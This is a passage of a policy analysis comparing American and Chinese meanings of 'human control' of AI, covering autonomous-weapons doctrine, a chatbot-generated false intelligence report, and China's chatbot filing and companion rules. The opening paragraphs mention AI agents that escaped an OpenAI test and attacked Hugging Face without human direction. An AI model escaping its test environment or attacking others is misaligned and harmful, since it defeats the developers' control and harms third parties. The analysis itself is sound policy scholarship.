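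In the same October interview, Bessent called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence exaggerated and unhelpful, and said that the laboratories should regulate themselves. He thus accepted that agents could escape control but left prevention mainly to their developers. China's 2023 initiative also gave developers this task, so the two governments are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests. Elbalad, citing Xinhua, reported that Xi spoke in Washington in September about exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits and preventing its misuse. That wording does not cover the Hugging Face case, because no person had directed the agents to attack the company.

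Bessent came closest to a practical commitment on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Ten days later, after the Shenzhen meeting, Mint reported that he described the leaders' agreement only in terms of military decisions. This narrower remark does not prove that the technical agenda had been dropped, because the 10 November speech was about what he expected from the dialogue. But the agreement he attributed to the two presidents did not mention testing, correcting or stopping AI systems.

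Even an exchange between the two governments on testing before release might not have covered the July incident, because the agents broke out during a test and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. To cover such a case, the governments would have to include models that companies use only internally and agree on who must be able to stop those models.

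## Control as a human decision in the use of force

Even if an AI system did exactly what its makers wanted, the question of who decides to open fire would remain. The United States and China had both written about this years before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The main American text is an order to the US armed forces. China set out its position in papers for other governments at the United Nations, and it is not publicly known to have a comparable order for the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

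### What the American directive requires

The American order is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), sorts weapons by whether an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a class of ship does not. A missile that homes in on the tank its gunner chose is semi-autonomous, while one that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

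The directive permits both kinds, as Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment," which is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a person can exercise judgment long before the weapon acts. The directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop." The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that the standard requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

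Suppose a warship's captain expects a missile attack and switches the ship's defensive guns to automatic for an hour. She has judged the threat, the place and the duration. The guns then select the targets, and nobody approves each shot because a person couldn't do it fast enough. The Pentagon would say she exercised human judgment. It is less clear that a human was "involved in any military decisions", which is how Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding.

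Much of the directive concerns technical control. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Before the armed forces field a weapon that needs special approval, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. These requirements are more concrete than the one about judgment, a term the directive does not define.

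Autonomous weapons must pass a senior review twice, before formal development and before fielding. The first review requires approval from the under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it.

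The captain's guns are exempt from senior review if they defend a crewed ship against sudden attack, fire only at equipment and have an operator who can intervene. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. By 2019, seven years after the policy's first version, no weapon was publicly known to have gone through a review, so it's hard to judge how strict the reviewers would be.

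The 2023 revision did little to change this. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core remained the same. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, called the text an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems these weapons raise.

The directive also leaves out cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. It would not cover an American military AI agent that broke into an enemy's computers, or software that only advises the people who choose targets.

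### Pressure on the directive in 2026

The 2023 text did not change in 2025. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published after June 2026, still gave January 2023 as the date of the text's last update. But the policy around it changed quickly in 2025.

On 9 January the Pentagon, now also calling itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy memorandum. "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026) began from Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. According to 卢, the strategy would move the American armed forces towards an "AI-first" way of fighting and bring AI more quickly into training, intelligence analysis and combat systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also promised an "AI-first warfighting force across all domains" in a speech at SpaceX, the American news programme Democracy Now! reported.

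The Pentagon also told AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the magazine called unprecedented coercive actions. Under the new policy, suppliers can't set limits on military use beyond those in law. Since American policy allows autonomous weapons, a company that wants a person to approve each strike can't insist on it in a contract. Anthropic was asking for tighter human control of military AI than its own government would accept, which makes it difficult to speak of a single American position.

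On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that month asking what would protect soldiers and allies if a fast revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. Gallego (2026) valued the existing procedures because they make weapons work as intended and allow people to stop them.

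The argument was about the directive's scope and definitions as well as how strict its rules should be. CSIS wanted the directive to treat the software that connects sensors, analysts and weapons as a weapon system, which would widen the directive's reach. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the American law and policy journal Just Security, called for updating the definitions without changing them wholesale.

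The deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 text is still the safest guide to American doctrine. Congress may also legislate. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found provisions on autonomous weapons in drafts of the defence act for 2027. A law would be harder to undo than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

### China's test for an unacceptable weapon

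China takes part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In a position paper of April 2018 it listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. In its working paper of July 2022 it used nearly the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons:

1. The weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
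2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
3. Nobody can terminate the operation once it has started.
4. The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. The weapon learns by itself from its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China wrote that its list was not exhaustive, but it presented the five items as the basic characteristics of one kind of weapon. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to count as that kind.

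Two example weapons show how demanding that is. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into the radars. The second is a hypothetical small armed drone that uses a camera to recognise enemy soldiers and attacks them without an operator's approval, though the operator watches and can call it back.

| Characteristic | Harpy anti-radar drone | Invented soldier-hunting drone |
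|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | Arguable: a crew picks the area, then the drone works alone | No: an operator watches throughout |
| Impossible to terminate | Arguable: the crew launches it and leaves it to search | No: the operator can call it back |
| Kills regardless of target | No: it attacks radars | No: it looks for soldiers, even if it makes mistakes |
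| Learns beyond expectations | No | No: engineers update it between flights |

Neither weapon counts as unacceptable under this definition, even though the hypothetical one hunts people and attacks without human approval. The fourth characteristic, indiscriminate killing, alone excludes almost every weapon from the category, because a weapon that kills whatever it meets would already break the laws of war. Few commanders would want a weapon with the third characteristic, since they could not call it off if their own troops advanced into its path.

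Under the American directive, both drones would count as autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could field them for these attacks only after senior review or a waiver, so senior officials would be responsible for the decision. China's list does not make anyone responsible for approving a weapon that falls outside it.

The 2022 paper allows "acceptable" weapons a high degree of autonomy if they obey the laws of war and people keep constant control over them and the power to intervene. This requirement is in one respect stricter than the American text, which lets the armed forces, with senior officials' approval, field an autonomous weapon that an operator can't override. The Harpy might not meet the paper's requirement, because nobody may be able to suspend it after launch. It would then be neither acceptable nor unacceptable, and the paper gives no rule for what a government should do with such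 a weapon.

At the 2018 talks, the Chinese delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but specified that the ban would not cover developing them. When the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, the United States voted for it and China abstained.

China's December 2021 position paper on the military use of AI covers more than weapons that choose their own targets. It asks governments to keep weapon systems under human control, ensure that people can stop them at any time, and treat humans as ultimately responsible for what the weapons do. It also calls for the necessary interaction between people and machines throughout a weapon's life, from research to use. In March 2026, the defence ministry similarly called for humans to lead military AI. Like the American directive, the 2021 paper combines military human control,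 meaning the decision to fire a weapon, with technical control, meaning the power to stop it.

### What Chinese practice suggests

Because the PLA publishes so little of its doctrine, scholars have to infer it from other evidence. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, described China's 2018 position as strategic ambiguity, since China could support a ban in public while its narrow definition left the PLA free to develop what it wanted. Her earlier study, *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), found that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human decision-making. She also saw reasons why the PLA might keep people in charge, including its tradition of centralised command.

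In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode examine what Chinese institutions do with weapons as well as what diplomats say about them, because they think practice helps to create norms. If armies keep designing systems that leave the operator less to decide, that smaller role can come to seem normal even if no government has argued for it. The same applies to American missile defences, which operators have run in automatic modes for decades.

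*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a CSET report by Sam Bresnick, found doubts on the Chinese side too. It reviewed Chinese journal articles in which defence experts worried that military AI was unreliable and hard to trust. Many of them feared the consequences of the machine speed that Kania's sources looked forward to. Both groups can be representative, since the PLA is large and its journals publish debate as well as policy.

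*Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, draws on PLA media, patents and procurement records, and cautions that these sources do not necessarily represent official policy. A patent shows that somebody in the system wanted a tool, but not whether officers use it or who checks its output. The outside evidence so far suggests that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions. Outsiders have not yet seen its public commitment to human control tested.

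### When approval stops being control

Both doctrines assume that the person responsible for a decision is able to make it, and the first obstacle to this is time. Kitsch Liao, an Atlantic Council analyst, told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. According to Democracy Now!, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, gave a similar reason for American use, saying that AI tools help his forces sift vast amounts of data in seconds. If both sides speed up, each has a reason to shorten the time its officers take to check the AI's findings.

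A person under pressure may also trust the machine too much, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, software in an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had little time to question the classification, and they decided to fire, killing both airmen.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat wary of its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among those who knew AI well. The participants weren't soldiers and weren't under fire, so the experiment can't measure the bias in a real command post. But it suggests that a short course in AI could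 make an officer more likely to trust its advice too readily.

The United States reportedly used AI to select targets at scale for the first time in the 2026 war with Iran. In late February, an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that investigators had identified two central failures: somebody missed an intelligence analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information.

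Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who said that officials had failed to notice subtle changes in satellite images, and that human analysts had overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the targeting database. An internet search might have prevented the strike. If this account is right, more automation could have saved the children, and a rule requiring a human decision would not have helped. Defenders of the flexible American wording can fairly cite this case, though it doesn't show that a machine would have done better across thousands of targets.

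It can also be impossible to find out afterwards how a decision was made. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, investigated an American strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. A military spokesperson later told Airwars that there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes. A government that cannot tell whether AI played a part in its own attacks will struggle to prove to another government that a human controlled them.

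### The ship with the wrong cargo

On 18 September 2026 CNN published the clearest example so far of human approval based on a machine's mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated across the American armed forces that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

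Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, from the Israeli news site, gives a full summary of CNN's account:

- An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
- The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.
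- The analyst used AI a second time, to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out.
- The armed forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were in the air.
- Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it and found the mistake.

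One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

The story rests on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* added that nobody has disclosed which checks the report passed through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. It is also unknown why the officials took a second look. The system worked, though very late, if a rule required them to, but it was luck if one officer happened to be suspicious.

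People made every decision in this chain. The analyst chose to ask the chatbot, accepted its answer and circulated the result. Officers decided to prepare a boarding, and other people called it off. A rule that humans must always be involved in military decisions would have been satisfied throughout, even if the boarding party had gone aboard and started shooting.

The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. A raw chatbot answer might have made a reader cautious, but the finished report looked like ordinary intelligence, in the standard format that officers are used to trusting. An officer who approved the boarding could have weighed the risk of stopping a ship with nuclear parts on board, but would have had no reason to ask whether the parts existed. In Chin and colleagues' terms, people still did the deciding but no longer did the sensing.

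Neither country's weapons doctrine covers the analyst's chatbot. It was not a weapon system, so the American directive did not apply, and it does not resemble the machine described in China's five characteristics. CSIS's proposal to regulate the whole chain from sensor to weapon might have covered it, depending on whether the chatbot counted as part of that chain.

The rules that did apply seem to have been weak. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, also drawing on CNN, reported that parts of the American government use different AI systems under different rules, with no single standard for checking what the systems produce. A source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. TechRadar reported that more than 1.3 million of the Pentagon's personnel had used GenAI.mil, its generative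 AI service, within five months. A requirement to mark AI-written findings and have a second person compare them with the original documents would probably help more than another promise of human involvement, but it would take up time that the tools are meant to save.

Liao told VOA that there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. The ship case comes close to one. It differs from the Hugging Face attack because the chatbot gave a wrong answer that people believed, and pursued no goal of its own.

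Chinese state television reported the incident differently. 卢 describes a military AI system having a serious "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's confident falsehood, during an American patrol on the high seas. The report describes the ship as a merchant vessel sailing normally and does not mention that it was Chinese. The omission might have been meant to avoid inflaming opinion between two summits, though nothing in the broadcast confirms that. The report then discusses Hegseth's strategy and compares the dangers of AI with those of nuclear weapons, the subject of the two countries' 2024 understanding.

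### Why each side prefers its wording

The American government explained its use of "appropriate" in a paper for the UN talks in August 2018. It argued that the term is flexible because no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. What matters, in its view, is that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, which they sometimes do better than a person could by hand. For example, a guided weapon can hit its target and spare the house next door. On this view, requiring direct human control could make attacks less accurate and more harmful to civilians.

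The United States also has a competitive reason to avoid a strict rule on human control. The Congressional Research Service reports that some senior American defence leaders think the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A strict rule would bind the United States immediately, while its officials could not easily check whether the PLA was following the same rule. The definition of "failure" in Directive 3000.09 shows a similar concern. Under that definition, reducing the risk of failure does not mean minimising it by never engaging targets.

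China justifies its wording mainly by its effect on relations between states. The 2021 paper warns against an arms race, asks governments not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and urges major powers in particular to be prudent. In the paper, human control is meant to limit rivalry between states as well as machines. A general limit would also help a country that believes it is behind, because it would slow the leader most, but this does not make the argument insincere. American officials found the flexible wording convenient for their own reasons.

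The narrow definition of unacceptable weapons also has a practical advantage for Beijing. As Kania suggested, China can call for a ban on the use of the most extreme weapons while continuing to develop everything else. Its broader phrase, "always under human control", commits China to little as long as nobody has agreed what it requires of an officer. American negotiators might object that, read literally, the phrase could rule out missiles that nobody can recall after launch, which both armed forces already own. Chinese negotiators could reply that "appropriate" has no lower limit, so an army could find it appropriate to leave target selection to weapons for a whole war.

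## Control as state regulation of AI services and content

By the end of June 2026, more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Generative AI services produce text, images, sound or video on request, and the Chinese state decides which of them may open to the public and what they may produce. The United States has no general system of this kind, and its president says he opposes one. But the US government tells AI companies whom they may serve and, when it is the customer, what their models should be like.

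### How a chatbot reaches the Chinese public

Suppose a company in Chengdu develops Lantern, a chatbot that answers general questions. The main rules it faces are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA (2023) provides them in English.

The measures do not apply while the company is only developing Lantern. They exempt companies and research institutes that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public, however capable the system is. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run a test like the one OpenAI's agents broke out of in July 2026 without filing anything under these measures. The test might still fall under ethics rules that regulators issued in March 2026, which require expert review of certain high-risk work (Latham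 & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The August 2025 draft of those rules listed research on highly autonomous decision systems for such review, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

Once the company decides to release Lantern, it has to answer for how Lantern was built. The training data must come from lawful sources, and the company needs people's consent to use their personal information. The workers who label the data must follow written rules, and the company must spot-check their work. Inspectors can ask the company to explain all of this and how its algorithms work.

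An April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment from every provider of generative AI to the public. The final text requires one only from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023). A general chatbot like Lantern almost certainly needs one, because users can ask it about politics.

The company can carry out this assessment itself or hire another firm. A Chinese standards committee set out the tests in February 2024 in a technical document, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The document lists 31 risks in five groups:

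- breaches of the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of public virtues, including incitement against the state
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as theft of trade secrets
- violations of other people's rights, such as privacy
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice

Only two of the 31 risks belong to the last group, the one closest to technical control. Human reviewers check at least 1,000 of the model's answers, and 90% of those answers must show none of the risks.

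The document requires two sets of test questions. Lantern must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% in the other, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. The company therefore can't pass by making Lantern refuse every awkward question, and Lantern has to discuss the Party in acceptable terms, which is harder than avoiding the subject.

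The committee later turned the document into a national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation of it. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that writes about compliance, reports that the standard calls for at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions, and limits contaminated training data to 5%. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but companies that must submit an assessment have good reason to follow it.

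The company then files with its local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing nationally. In practice the filing works much like a licence, although the Chinese word for it, bei'an (备案), literally means putting something on record. The Financial Times, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), reported that officials tested companies' models with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company said that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

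If the company had built Lantern on another firm's filed model, it would only have had to register with the local office. Either way, Lantern must show the name of the model and its filing or registration number on a prominent page.

### Duties after launch

Since 1 September 2025, Lantern's output has also needed two labels, according to Mondaq. One is visible to the reader, such as a line stating that AI generated the text. The other is in the file's metadata, hidden information that software can read. Outside China, the European Union's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content, and California has passed similar laws for large services.

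The content duties are more distinctive. Under the 2023 measures, Lantern must uphold the core socialist values and must not produce material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The same article covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, and later clauses deal with discrimination, copyright and privacy. The company bears the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so if a user gets Lantern to write a separatist pamphlet, the company can't use the user's request as a defense.

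When the company finds such an answer, it must stop the output, correct the model, for example by further training, and report to the authorities. Guidance from September 2025 sorts incidents into four grades. According to Mondaq, serious breaches of the core socialist values can rank alongside large data leaks. The company must report such incidents immediately if five occur within 24 hours, if they affect more than 10,000 users or if they might have a bad influence on society. A provider thus has to watch its system closely, correct it and sometimes switch it off, as technical control also requires, but the guidance grades politically offensive answers on the same scale as technical failures.

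If a company breaks the 2023 measures and no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn it, criticise it publicly or order corrections. If it refuses to make corrections or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. They can also have non-compliant foreign services blocked.

Mondaq reports that by June 2025 platforms guided by Shanghai's cyberspace office had removed or blocked more than 820,000 pieces of unlawful information and taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline. That month the office also summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a chat app whose characters had produced vulgar content. The removals covered unauthorised cloning of faces and voices as well as unfiled products, so the totals do not measure political censorship.

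### When the chatbot becomes a companion

Suppose that in 2027 the company gives Lantern a character called Auntie Lin, who remembers each user's troubles and asks about them the next day. Lantern would then come under the rules on human-like services that took effect on 15 July 2026. These cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins notes that they exclude customer service, work assistants and education, among other uses, if these involve no continuing emotional interaction. The boundary could be hard to draw. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that a "work assistant" that remembers employees' moods and expresses feelings might still fall within the rules.

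The Chinese state had wanted products like Auntie Lin. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) point out in a Chinese university journal that the 2017 national AI plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction. They approve of the new rules but think the rules define key concepts poorly and treat vulnerable users too crudely.

Before Auntie Lin launches, the company must carry out a second safety assessment, separate from Lantern's first one, and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office. It must repeat the assessment when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers how the service handles a user in crisis, how long people spend on it and how it protects children and old people. App stores must confirm that the company has completed the assessment before they list the service.

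The rules include the familiar bans on political content, but much of the rest concerns the relationship between the machine and its user:

- Auntie Lin may not flatter users excessively, manipulate them emotionally or encourage them to depend on her.
- She may not act as a virtual relative or partner to a child.
- Where a user shows signs of addiction, the company must remind them that they are talking to an AI, and show a usage reminder after every two hours of continuous use.
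- If a user threatens suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once, and Auntie Lin may not try to talk them out of it.

The last duty makes enforceable the right to leave, which the 2021 ethical norms set out without any penalty. A provider that ignores this right can now face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. These fines are small for a large company, but regulators can also order it to stop providing the service.

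The rules had a quick effect. Mondaq's commentary reported that the operators of many leading AI apps announced plans to close their agent services on 15 July, while some moved them to dedicated apps. Only one of the 133 services that completed national filing in September and October offered human-like interaction. Companies may have found the rules too burdensome, though some were probably also waiting to see how regulators would apply them.

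### What the filing numbers show

The CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the latest totals. The earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color.

| Date | Services with a national filing | Apps registered locally on top of filed models |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
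| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first ten months of 2026 added 497 national filings, compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. This growth suggests that the system does not simply keep AI away from the Chinese public. But the totals count only services that succeeded, and nobody outside the regulator can say how strict the examination is without knowing how many failed or gave up. ABC Color also warns that the figures do not equal the number of models or companies, since one company can file several services.

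Foreign brands can complete the filing process too. On 15 July the regulator announced filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, according to *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* from the Chinese technology site 天极网. The site added that, according to earlier leaks, Apple would use Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, for the cloud part of its service.

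### Three uses of "controllable"

Kekong, or "controllable", entered China's national AI policy before any of these rules. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called for the "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) development of AI. Xi used the same three words at study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in October 2018 and April 2025. The meaning of these words depends on the sentence they appear in.

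In its simplest sense, kekong describes a reliable product, which is a matter of technical control. The 2017 plan's use is close to this sense, since the term appears in a passage on safety risks and the need to prevent them early.

"Controllable" can also imply compliance with the law. In the April 2025 speech, Xi asked for faster work on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. Here regulation makes AI controllable, and engineering safeguards are only one of the means.

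The third use concerns foreign suppliers. In the same speech Xi called for a system of AI hardware and software that was zizhu kekong (自主可控), meaning that China should own the technology and not depend on anyone abroad for it. An American reader could misread the literal translation, "autonomous and controllable", as describing a machine that acts on its own under human supervision. The 2023 measures serve Xi's aim by encouraging domestic algorithms, chips and software. The rules on human-like services do the same, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

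Lantern could be controllable in some of these senses but not others. It might give correct medical advice and avoid every forbidden subject, but run on American chips that Washington can stop the company from buying. It might run on Chinese chips and obey the law, but invent the dose of a medicine. It might also describe a banned protest truthfully, which would satisfy an engineer but get the company into trouble. A Chinese official who calls for "controllable" AI could want any of these problems solved, so a translator who always writes "under control" loses the distinction.

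American policy lends some support to the third use. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres in other countries. It exempts companies based in the United States.

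### What Washington directs

President Trump has said publicly that government should leave AI alone, though he has also supported some regulation. At the Asia-Pacific summit, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" super intelligence and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he posted on the day of the September summit that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". But VOA also quoted him as saying that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, which CNA described as moderate ones for safety. These remarks are compatible if his main objection is to international bodies and to laws that would slow American companies. His administration has always treated AI companies as subject to government direction.

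The US government also exercised regulatory control in June 2026, when it suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Under China's filing system, regulators assess whether a service is fit for the Chinese public, whereas the American order blocked foreigners from using an American service. For a customer abroad, however, the result is much the same as if a regulator had refused to approve the service. A Chinese official could cite the order as a reason to want technology that no foreign government can switch off.

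The administration also uses its purchasing power. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and are ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it is meant to keep out. A supplier that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for replacing its model.

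The order sets a rule for what models produce, based on a political judgment about which views distort the truth. A Chinese official might well see a likeness to China's core socialist values. But the order covers only what the government buys. A company can still sell everyone else in America a model whose opinions no agency would accept. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "any lawful use" shows how hard the government can press as a customer, but Anthropic could refuse the contract and stay in business.

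The White House accord of September 2026 relies on even less compulsion. Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the text covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Unlike China's filing system, it covers how companies manage the technology, not which answers their AI services may give. It is therefore closer to technical control, but a company can abandon it without breaking the law.

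American states and courts compel AI companies in some of the ways that Washington avoids. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, and Mondaq's commentary finds that it defines them in largely the same way as the Chinese rules. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI, publish their safeguards against self-harm and remind children every three hours to take a break. The mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI after he killed himself following long use of its chatbots. That case and several similar ones ended in settlements, and the company removed open-ended chat for under-18s. American families can force changes after harm has occurred, while the Chinese regulator examines the product before launch.

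### Does China's "human control" mean state control?

Good evidence supports the suspicion that "human control" is a polite name for state control, though the experts closest to that evidence make a narrower claim. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* includes a note that the draft standard mainly aims to stop AI from producing content the Communist Party objects to. The note's examples include criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, but also pornography, bullying and copyright infringement, which many democracies restrict too. ABC Color similarly describes the 2023 measures as part of Beijing's system for controlling information on the internet. Neither source offers this as an explanation of the diplomatic phrase.

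The structure of the rules supports their reading. The state controls the company, which in turn controls the AI. The measures require an assessment when a service might influence public opinion, not when it could break into a computer or copy itself. Even the most powerful model in China could fall outside the measures if its maker kept it in-house. The only duty the measures state for inspectors is to keep what they learn confidential, and inspectors are not required to justify a refusal.

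This may not be the whole of Chinese policy. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that influential Chinese scientists and policy advisers had begun to take catastrophic risks from advanced AI seriously, and that their concerns were reaching the leadership. Framework 2.0's concern about AI competing with humanity fits his argument, since a list of banned subjects would not prevent that danger.

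Chinese commentators stress protection of the user. Chen Liang, dean of a school of AI law in Chongqing, told Economic Information Daily that the July 2026 rules would discourage companies from maximising the time people spend with chatbots. Hong Kong China News Agency (2026) wrote that the rules require human-like AI to "assist" and "serve" people. Chen was speaking to a state newspaper, so his praise is weak evidence of Beijing's motives, but the rules on leaving a conversation and on suicidal users would make little sense if Beijing cared only about political speech.

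The English text of the 2023 measures, China's main rules for chatbots, contains neither "human control" nor "controllable". The Chinese state used "human control" in papers on weapons, ethics and extreme risks, so "state control" is a poor reading of the phrase in those papers.

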